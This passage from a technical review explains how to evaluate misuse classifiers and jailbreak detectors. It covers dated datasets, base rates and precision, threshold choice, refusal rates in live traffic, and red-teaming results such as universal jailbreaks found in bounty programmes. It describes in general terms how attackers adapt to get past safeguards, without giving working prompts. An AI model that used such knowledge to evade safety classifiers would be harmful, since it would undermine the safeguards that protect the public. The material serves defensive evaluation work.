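About three quarters of the jailbreaks have simulated dates. Nobody knows whether people used jailbreaks in proportion to the votes on a website. Half of the draws follow total votes, which accumulate slowly, so old favourites keep being drawn. Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-labelling to slow drift, but the simulation may have caused some of that slowness.

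The 3,000 prompts also contain only 76 different jailbreak texts, each used about 39 times on average. If one text made up 5% of a month's jailbreaks and the detector always missed it, that text alone would cause a 5% miss rate. The rise to 5.5% could therefore reflect just a few texts. After the first week in which a text appears, the retrained detector has usually seen it before, so its low miss rate largely measures how well it recognises jailbreaks already in circulation. That is useful because people reuse jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence of how well the detector catches new ones.

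Harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, as described in the earlier section on shortcuts, and this could hide drift. The added harmful requests come from the same pool throughout the ten months, so a detector that recognised those requests, or the style of the websites, would keep working even if it had stopped recognising the jailbreaks.

The dates of the harmless prompts also need checking. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) describes WildChat as running from April 2023 to May 2024, but the jailbreaks begin in late February. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should find out which harmless prompts were in the first month of training, because a mismatch in dates would break the second rule.

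The detector is built on Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024, after every jailbreak in the benchmark had appeared. The model's original training text may well have included jailbreaks from late 2023, which the test treats as unseen. A detector actually built in March 2023 would not have had this advantage and might have declined faster. For any classifier built on a language model, the first rule has to cover that model's training data as well as the examples the developer added.

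Lastly, the benchmark is limited to single prompts and reusable jailbreaks written by people, all from ten months of one early year. Piet and colleagues used only one starting month, so their result could be unusually good or bad by chance, as DREBIN's could be in a single year. They repeated the training ten times, but always with the same dates, so the repetitions don't show how much the result depends on the starting month.

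### New users and new models

Repeating the test on newer data is difficult because few misuse datasets have dates. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, introduces JailbreakDB, which combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless ones from 14. Each entry records the system prompt, the user's prompt, the label, the source and the tactic, but no date. Where the source is an earlier dataset, a builder can use its publication date as the latest date the prompt could have been written. This is enough to keep some prompts out of an older training set, but not to plot results by month.

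Harmless prompts are easier to date, and they change too. Seegmiller and Preum divided the English prompts in WildChat into 12 successive periods. They fine-tuned some language models on prompts and answers from earlier periods only, and others on data that ran up to a later period. They then compared the models' answers to prompts from the later period. For example, a model trained on periods 0 to 3 lost 53% of the comparisons on prompts from period 7 and tied 15%. As the gap between periods grew, the prompts became less similar and the models trained on older data lost more often.

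These were chat models, not misuse classifiers, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The study is still a good reason to update the harmless examples along with the attacks, since a classifier could start flagging new kinds of ordinary requests. Prompts also differed more between regions than between periods. On a similarity scale where lower values mean a bigger difference, prompts from different regions averaged 0.05, compared with 0.54 for prompts from different periods. A launch in a new country could therefore change a classifier's traffic more than several months of drift.

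New models change the requests people send in at least two ways. Developers train them to resist known jailbreaks, so people abandon those and look for others. New abilities also make new requests possible. For example, nobody could hide a harmful request among entire code repositories until models could read that much text. Neither Seegmiller and Preum nor Piet and colleagues isolated the effect of a model release. A builder with access to traffic could do so by comparing requests from the weeks before and after a release. The builder should also record which model each prompt was written for.

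### Dates to record

Four dates are worth storing with every example.

| Date | Use | Nearest date for an Android app |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Shows how attacks develop | Last change to the code |
| First seen, in public or in traffic | Shows what a classifier would have faced in a given month | Upload to an app store |
| Collected | Shows what the builder could have found at the time | Download by AndroZoo |
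| Labelled | Identifies the policy and the version of the judge behind the label | VirusTotal scan |

The date of writing is often unknown, since somebody may post a jailbreak months after writing it. The builder should then record the date of the earliest known copy as the latest possible date of writing, and mark it as an estimate. Synthetic prompts have an exact date, but a model that writes jailbreaks in 2026 may be imitating examples from 2023, so these prompts are no substitute for recent attacks.

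The newest examples are the most useful for measuring drift, but people have had the least time to check their labels. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their test in 2016 partly because they expected antivirus labels to take about a year to settle. A builder can include recent examples sooner if the dataset records when each one was labelled and someone rechecks the labels later.

**The date of the test.** For some classifiers, the date of the test also matters, because many open models automatically insert the current date into the system prompt, the hidden text that a model reads before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date. Across six models and four ordinary benchmarks, moving between two dates from 2024 to 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, though total scores moved by only about two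 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, a different date made between 15% and 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail. It could also change whether a monitor that reads activations flagged a prompt.

This matters to builders who label jailbreaks by whether they succeed, and to anyone testing a probe. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default. The researchers recommend setting the date by hand, saving it with the results and reporting it.

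With these dates, a developer can set the threshold on older data, keep it fixed, and report recall and the false positive rate for each later period. Reporting recall at exactly 0.1% false positives, as the JailbreaksOverTime tables do, usually requires choosing the threshold from test results, which aren't available in advance. The developer should also separate attacks first seen after training ended from older ones still circulating, because a classifier may catch all the older attacks but miss most of the new ones.

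Outsiders cannot retrain a company's classifier on rolling windows, but they can run each released version on the whole dated set. If last year's version does worse on recent prompts than on older ones and this year's does not, the old version is out of date. If both do worse, the recent prompts are probably harder.

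## Setting the proportion of misuse and reporting errors

A builder with well-dated examples still has to decide what share of them should be harmful. The share of harmful examples can differ between the classifier's training data (the training ratio), the evaluation set (the test ratio) and the traffic it classifies in use (the base rate). Builders choose the training and test ratios, but the base rate depends on the users, and for AI misuse it is probably far lower than any ratio a builder would choose.

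### Why Android researchers test with 10% malware

Pendlebury and colleagues' third rule, after two about dates, is that the share of malware in the test set should be close to its share among apps in circulation. An unnamed company told them this share was about 6%, a measurement study found about 8%, and Google's 2017 security report suggested 6% to 10%, while 18.8% of the apps in AndroZoo were malicious. They settled on 10% and let it vary between 8% and 12% from month to month. This figure is specific to Android, and in records of software downloads on desktop computers, malicious files are the majority.

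They repeated their two-year test with either 10% or 90% malware in the training data to see what a wrong ratio does. They raised the share of malware in the test data by removing goodware. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Malware in training | Test with 10% malware | Test with 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
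| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |

A MaMaDroid detector trained on 90% malware had an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set that was also 90% malware, but 0.30 on a test set that differed only in having more goodware. A program that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on the first test set, so neither this 0.96 nor the other detector's 0.94 is evidence that the detector can recognise malware.

The reason is in the formula for precision. If π is the share of malware in the test, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

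precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Removing goodware at random leaves recall and the false positive rate unchanged, but it raises precision, and therefore F1, because fewer harmless apps remain to cause false alarms. The detectors trained on 10% malware gained little because their main fault was missing malware, and removing goodware does not change how much malware they miss.

The disagreement about Android's true malware ratio is small enough to tolerate when setting the test ratio. DREBIN's average precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.48 in the realistic test correspond to a false positive rate of about 1.8%. By the formula, its precision would be about 0.63 with 6% malware and 0.86 with 18.8%, while its F1 would rise only from 0.55 to 0.62.

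The 10% figure may also be out of date. Kan and colleagues kept it in the extended version of *TESSERACT* but warned against treating it as a universal benchmark and advised researchers to reassess it regularly. Chow and colleagues found that the share of malware in AndroZoo changes from month to month. They kept 10% for consistency between datasets, since finding the true figure would require help from companies.

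The proportion of misuse also depends on the unit counted. The share of malicious apps in a store differs from the share of malicious installations because people install some apps far more often than others. In AI misuse, the share could refer to messages, conversations or users, and one persistent attacker can send thousands of messages.

### The training ratio

DREBIN did worse on the realistic test after training on 90% malware (0.45) than after training on 10% (0.58). With more malware in the training data, a detector flags more apps of both kinds, so recall rises and precision falls. Training on the ratio expected in use keeps the total number of errors lowest, but a company might accept some extra false alarms to catch more malware. Pendlebury and colleagues propose a search for the best compromise:

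1. Set aside the newest part of the training data for validation, with a realistic share of malware.
2. Train a detector on the rest, also at the realistic ratio.
3. Remove some of the goodware, keeping the apps that the detector finds hardest to classify, so that the share of malware rises by, say, five points. Train again.
4. Continue until half of the training data is malware. Of the versions that stay within a chosen error limit, keep the one with the best F1, precision or recall on the validation set.

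The validation ratio stays fixed during the search. Lowering a single detector's threshold also trades precision for recall, but retraining can change the shape of the boundary between malware and goodware as well as its position.

### One harmful conversation in 10,000

Suppose an AI company handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%. On an evaluation set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%.

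| Base rate | Precision | F1 | False alarms for each harmful conversation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10 | 95.5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 0.27 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 0.04 | 53 |

Android researchers' estimates of the malware base rate differ by a factor of about three. A builder who can't tell whether misuse is one conversation in 1,000 or one in 10,000 has a tenfold uncertainty, and should report precision at several base rates. The table also indicates how low the false positive rate has to be. If misuse is one conversation in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless conversations, for half of the flags to be correct.

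Following the Android rule literally would be impractical here. To include 1,000 harmful conversations at a base rate of one in 10,000, a builder would need ten million conversations. A balanced set serves just as well if the builder recomputes precision afterwards by weighting the harmless examples. With *n*₊ harmful and *n*₋ harmless examples, each harmful one counts once and each harmless one counts

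*w* = (*n*₊ / *n*₋) × (1 − π) / π

times. Take a set with 1,000 of each, on which the classifier catches 950 harmful conversations and wrongly flags five harmless ones. At one in 10,000, each harmless example counts 9,999 times, so the five false alarms become 49,995, and precision is 950 / 50,945, or 1.9% again.

Weighting magnifies sampling error. Five false alarms in 1,000 harmless examples are consistent with a true rate from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which puts precision between 0.8% and 5.5%. If the test happens to produce no false alarms, the calculated precision is 100% at every base rate. Weighting also assumes that the harmless examples resemble ordinary traffic. If half the set is hard negatives, the calculated precision will be far too low unless the builder weights hard negatives and ordinary conversations separately, each by its share of real use.

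### How many examples are enough

If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when *p* reaches 1%, so a clean result still allows a rate of about 1%. A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3 / *n*. (The 1.3% given earlier for the same number of prompts comes from a stricter, two-sided interval.)

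In Waibl and colleagues' content-moderation test, Qwen3Guard had a recall of 94.9% and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, this result is therefore compatible with any precision from about 0.9% to 100%. The illustrative classifier above, with its 5,000 false alarms per million conversations, would have a 22% chance of raising none on those 300 prompts. Waibl and colleagues ran the test five times, which shows how much the verdicts vary between runs, but five runs on the same 300 prompts tell us less about the false-alarm rate than one run on 1,500 different prompts would.

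The 95% margin of error for a recall of *r* measured on *n* harmful prompts is roughly 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*). With 100 harmful prompts in a category, the margin is about six percentage points either way at 90% recall and about ten at 50%. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

A comparison between two classifiers can be more precise than either score, because both classify the same prompts and only the prompts on which they disagree matter. Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test, which computes

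(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* is the number of prompts that only the first classifier gets right and *c* the number that only the second does. For a single comparison, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B both caught 92.9% of the harmful prompts, two points fewer than Qwen3Guard, but only PolyGuard-Qwen's difference from Qwen3Guard was significant. Two points are 22 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. If the disagreements had been 30 against 8, the test would give 12.7, and if they had been 100 against 78, it would give 2.7. (These splits are invented.) A builder should therefore publish the verdict on each prompt, or at least *b* and *c*, along with the totals.

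Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found no justification for the size of any of them, although 17 were large enough by statistical standards. They also compared three ways of choosing the size, using Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. The first, an existing method called DADA, finds the smallest random sample that represents general properties of apps, such as file size and permissions. The second applies DADA to malicious and harmless apps separately. The third, which they call STAS, does the same, then adds harmless apps until there are nine for every malicious one. They drew three datasets with each method. The last two columns give the average F1 over time.

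| Method | Malware | Goodware | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DADA | 206 (0.8%) | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| DADA for each class | 19,645 (42%) | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| STAS | 19,645 (10%) | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The first sample is large, but its 206 malicious apps over three years come to fewer than six a month, too few to train or test a detector. The second and third samples have the same amount of malware, and the scores fall when goodware is added. Chow and colleagues take this as a sign that the 42% ratio inflates results. But the ratio changed in both training and testing, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the change in testing.

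STAS is a reasonable way to get a sample that resembles Google Play, but it doesn't account for how precisely the sample can measure a false positive rate. Chow and colleagues also warn that it may underrepresent rare families. Someone building an evaluation set for a misuse classifier can instead start with what they want to measure and work out how many examples that requires. For instance, to tell a recall of 90% from one of 85% in each kind of harm, they need a few hundred examples of each kind, however large the whole set is.

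### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among the 300 harmless prompts in the evaluation set. The measured false positive rate is then zero by construction. A new harmless prompt from the same source still has a one in 301 chance of scoring higher than all 300, so the expected false positive rate in use is 0.33%. If one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, that means about 33 false alarms for every harmful conversation. Setting the threshold on validation data and then measuring the false positive rate on separate, unused test data reveals the error.

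Kramár and colleagues went further and left coding out of the ordinary short prompts in their validation set, although the test set's ordinary short prompts are all about coding. They also used the validation set to choose between 100 versions of each probe that differed only in their random starting weights. Another version often did much better on the test set than the chosen one, but if they had reported the best of 100 test scores, that score would have been partly due to luck.

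Cunningham and colleagues were less strict in one experiment, where they combined the scores of two classifiers using the weights that minimised successful attacks on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their best combination, so choosing the weights on the test set probably improved that result only a little.

A threshold also requires a decision about how many false alarms one missed attack is worth. Kramár and colleagues expressed theirs as a weighted error:

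(50*A* + 5*M* + 2*H*) / 57.

*A* is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, *M* the average miss rate across the kinds of attack, and *H* the average false positive rate on hard negatives. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these are 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives 2.04%. (The paper's formula attaches the weights to individual datasets, but its published results come out only if the weights apply to the three averages.)

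Kramár and colleagues justify the high weight on ordinary prompts by the rarity of attacks. Weights like these imply a judgement about costs that becomes visible only with a base rate. Leaving hard negatives aside, the average cost per prompt is

π × (cost of a miss) × *M* + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × *A*.

Giving *A* ten times the weight of *M* means treating a miss as (1 − π) / 10π times as bad as a false alarm. That is about ten times as bad if one prompt in 100 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is. So weights that seem to favour ordinary users can still make a missed attack count far more than a false alarm. A company could instead agree first on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, then derive the weights from that number and an estimated base rate.

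The weights also affect which classifier looks best. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 after finding that the resulting classifiers missed too many attacks. A version of the rolling-window probe had the lowest weighted error under the old weights but ranked seventh under the new ones, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the new weights, this version flagged 0.5% of ordinary short prompts, up from 0.11%, and missed 11.4% of short attacks, down from 17.6%. Changing a measure after seeing results can favour a preferred method, but Kramár and colleagues published both sets of results, so readers can check whether it did.

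Developers can also fix limits instead of weights. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried combinations of thresholds for a prompt classifier and a response classifier. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Looser limits of 5% applied to single WildChat prompts and to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Limits are easier to explain to users than weights, but under a 0.5-point limit, a classifier that adds 0.49 points of refusals passes and one that adds 0.51 fails. Kramár and colleagues tried a measure with such cutoffs and found the sudden jumps too confusing.

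### Refusals in live traffic

Real traffic is the best place to measure false alarms because nobody has to guess what ordinary users ask. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points, or between about 2,000 and 6,000 extra refusals per million conversations. Nearly all of the 19 were probably false alarms, because if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 5,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing any.

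The 0.38-point figure is for a classifier whose rules cover only chemical weapons. A version built by the same method for the broader rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by hired testers refused about 44%. Quoting the prototype's resistance to attack beside the later version's 0.38 points would wrongly suggest that one classifier achieved both, when the results come from different systems with different thresholds.

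The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 has lower rates. The table gives the share of production queries that each of four systems refused.

| System | Share refused | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

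The final figure of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier 0.38%, but most of that drop does not come from the new design, since the earlier design had already reached 0.073% when they rebuilt it. The two figures also measure different things, as 0.38% is the increase in refusals by the whole system and 0.05% is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged.

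Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. In production, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore the right order of magnitude but up to 2.6 times the production rate, and it gave no indication that one system would refuse about twice as much as the other.

A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate, but even without labelled traffic it puts an upper limit on the false positive rate and, for a given base rate, on precision. If the final system refuses 500 queries per million, its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. If 100 of the million are harmful, its precision is at most 20%, which it reaches only by catching all 100. Low precision is easier to accept in the early stages of a cascade. The probe in the final system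 passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, but the system refuses only 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flags go through.

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the refused conversations, but they can't estimate recall by sampling the conversations that the classifier let through, because too few of those are harmful. The illustrative classifier misses five harmful conversations in a million, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations that it let through would have only a 5% chance of containing one. Reviewers therefore have to measure recall on a labelled set of attacks, using the same threshold at which they measure the refusal rate.

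### Base rates in system cards

Companies sometimes publish figures in system cards that resemble base rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often the model's answers will break OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new last answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. It predicted that 0.0086% of turns would break the harassment policy and 0.07% would contain disallowed sexual content. These are rates of bad answers before any classifier filters them. The rate of attempted misuse could be much higher, because the model refuses many harmful requests.

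Figures this low also depend heavily on the labeller, which has a false positive rate of its own. If a labeller with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* flags a share *q* of the traffic, the true share is

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the labeller finds every violation but also wrongly flags five in 100,000 harmless turns. The true rate of harassment would then be about 3.6 in 100,000 instead of the published 8.6. With nine wrong flags in 100,000, false alarms alone could produce the published figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It mainly uses the forecasts to compare one model with another, which is safer as long as the labeller makes similar mistakes on both.

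The same card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase consists of attacks. OpenAI warns of friction for benign users and lets them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

Test results in system cards can't replace base rates either. OpenAI built the main content tests for GPT-6 Astra from difficult production conversations, ran them without the classifiers, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. SecureBio's results for the same model, quoted earlier, are closer to a recall (82.9%) and a false positive rate (4.7%). At those rates, if one in 1,000 requests of the kind SecureBio tested were harmful, about 1.7% of the refusals would be correct.

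A company that doesn't want to reveal how much misuse it sees can still publish its classifier's recall and its false positive rate on ordinary traffic, both at the threshold in use, along with the number of examples used to measure each. Readers can then calculate precision for any base rate they consider plausible.

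## Testing against attackers who adapt

Even a precise measurement of recall shows only how well a classifier catches attacks that somebody has already written down. A fixed evaluation set doesn't capture how a person whose request the classifier blocks can reword it, try again and learn from each verdict what gets through.

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the variations that an attacker might write. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through would be

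1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent. Small variations on one idea may all fail together, and an attacker who studies the verdicts may succeed much sooner. In either case, the 99% is a poor guide to how long a determined person would need.

### Natural change and deliberate evasion

A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attackers a system has to withstand. Arp and colleagues count an inappropriate threat model among their ten common faults. They advise researchers to assume in most cases that attackers will study the system and search for its weaknesses. They consider testing against such attackers mandatory, and recommend giving the testers full knowledge of how the system works where possible. A detector that withstands such a test should also withstand attackers who know less. If it fails, attackers without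 that knowledge might still never find the weakness.

Chow and colleagues limit their advice on datasets to natural change over time and leave deliberate attacks on a classifier to other research. The two overlap somewhat, because malware writers already disguise their code to get past antivirus products, and collections of dated samples include this disguised malware. But those writers were trying to evade the products in use at the time and had never seen the researcher's detector.

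In JailbreaksOverTime, what the detector catches in one week does not affect the next week's attacks. The low miss rates that Piet and colleagues achieved by retraining were therefore measured against attackers who did not react to the detector. BELLS-O also leaves out attacks optimised against a particular model.

A developer needs both kinds of test because a classifier can pass either one and fail the other. It might block skilled testers' attacks for weeks, then miss ordinary attacks a year later because people have started asking for new things. Combining the results in one score causes another problem. In an invented example, the builder of an evaluation set has added 100 attacks that testers found by searching for prompts that get past classifier A.

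| Attacks | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 recorded earlier | 855 (95%) | 810 (90%) |
| 100 found by searching against A | 0 | 70 (70%) |
| All 1,000 | 85.5% | 88% |

Classifier B has the better total, but nobody has tried to break it. A was certain to score zero on the attacks because the testers kept only the ones it had missed. If the set contained 200 such attacks, A's total would fall further even though the classifier had not changed. A builder who reuses attacks from an earlier search should record which system they were written against and report the results on them separately.

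### Where fixed attacks are useful

Fixed attacks give every system the same test, and a developer can easily rerun them after each change. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sends a single text prompt and cannot see the model's weights, hidden instructions or internal workings. They sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The underlying requests were the same, so the increase isn't due to a change of subject.

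Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones. One possible reason, among several that Maple and colleagues suggest, is that the models recognised the form of the jailbreak and refused. If so, an attacker who changed the form might succeed much more often than in the benchmark. The researchers tested models rather than separate classifiers, but their paired design would work for both.

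Anthropic's researchers also use fixed attacks. Sharma and colleagues report that a model with their classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human testers, none of whom had exchanges in the classifiers' training data. Separating the data by person is sensible because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, but nobody had revised those attacks after seeing how the probe classified them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can fit their systems to a limited set of cases.

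### Paying people to break the system

Both groups therefore added red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system with its developer's permission. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

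The researchers had an unprotected model answer each question, and used its answers to list the details that a harmful response would contain. A language model then graded the participants' results against the lists. No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. Under a stricter rule requiring similar detail, nobody got answers to more than six questions.

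The "more than 3,000 hours" often quoted for this test is the lower end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

One report seemed at first to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone on stored texts could not have found this error, because the classifier had flagged the text correctly.

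### Serious weaknesses per thousand queries

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had tested four systems in this way. They compared the systems by dividing the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" by the number of queries, because testers had made very different numbers of attempts on each system and a raw count would have favoured those tested least. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

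The table gives their results. The last column adds 95% intervals, calculated on the assumption that discoveries are independent.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
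| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The rate fell from one vulnerability in about 53,000 queries for the first system to one in 198,000 for the last. The intervals overlap a great deal because the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, there would be about a 15% chance that no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would be in the last system.

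Other results also suggest an improvement. Four attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours, and none of the bounty programme's attacks on the later systems did. The researchers also point out that the quickest discovery on the final system took 30 hours, longer than on any other system. This is weaker evidence, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery even if the systems are equally hard to break.

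None of these rates measures the chance that an attacker's next query will succeed. Someone who finds a working attack can reuse and share it until the company fixes the weakness.

### What changes the rate

The testers' skill matters a great deal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect in July 2026 using attacks assembled from 67 published or adapted components. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

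| Model with its safeguards | Random combinations that were universal | Expert's combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With the model and components held fixed, the expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order both ways, so success rates from a single test may be useful for comparing systems even when their absolute values mean little.

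Errors by the test's automatic graders also affected the counts of universal jailbreaks, which are probably too low. Compared with human labels, the graders missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed.

Timm and colleagues excluded methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's responses, because running them on so many combinations would have been too expensive. The zeros they report for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks, even though the set of attacks to choose from was very large. They present the test as a minimum standard that does not guarantee security.

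The Anthropic results also depended on the attackers' skill. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's published rate does not include those jailbreaks.

The number of queries is an uncertain measure of effort. Testers of the final system sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour, so some were probably using scripts. A thousand near-identical attempts from a script add as much to the denominator of a per-query rate as a thousand carefully written ones. Testers of the first two systems had limited credits for queries. Anthropic removed this limit for the last two, which may have encouraged people to send more queries and so lowered the rate.

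The researchers also counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This is reasonable, but a stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more users may exceed 5% and have their queries added to the denominator.

For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with grading lists. Most of these changes should have made serious weaknesses easier to find, which would make the low rates at which testers found them more impressive. But the smaller rewards for partial attacks may have discouraged some testers, and the new questions may have been harder. The systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers think the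 classifiers matter more than the models.

**When to stop.** If it takes 100,000 queries on average to find a serious weakness, a company that ends its test at the first discovery has an even chance of finishing within about 69,000 queries and reporting a rate at least 1.4 times the true one. A company that keeps extending the test until the rate looks good would understate the rate. Fixing the number of queries or the closing date in advance avoids both errors. If the testers then find nothing, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 / *n*, as given earlier. For 198,000 queries, that limit is 0.015 per thousand, three times the rate in the table for the final system.

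### Matching the testers to the attackers

Official guidance mostly concerns how to make such a test resemble a real threat. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, advises developers to compare the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the attackers they are worried about. If the testers have less, the developer should make their task easier, for instance by giving them more access or dividing the task into parts. Testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and have no incentives that conflict with breaking it. NIST also suggests waiving the terms of service so that testers can continue after many blocked requests, which might get an ordinary user's account suspended.

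The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks developers to start by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering. It accepts red-teaming and fixed datasets as evidence, recommends involving outside parties, and calls for regular reassessment because new jailbreaks appear.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards, then puts that estimate into a model of how much the AI assistant would help people do harm. For this purpose, the hours that people of known skill need to evade the safeguards are more informative than the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because 50 hours of work may deter an impulsive user but not an organised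 group.

Companies have no common way of reporting any of this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* calls for standard figures on how easily people can bypass safeguards, along with false positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major form in which a company offers a model, because safeguards may differ between them.

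A developer could test whether a new classifier is harder to break than the old one by running both in the same campaign and assigning testers to them at random, with the same questions, rewards and closing date. If vulnerabilities were as rare as in Anthropic's tests of its earlier design, the developer would need roughly 2.5 million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new classifier had halved the rate. The developer could get more information from the same campaign by also comparing how many target questions each tester managed to answer, because partial successes are more common.

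## Releasing the set so that others can repeat the test

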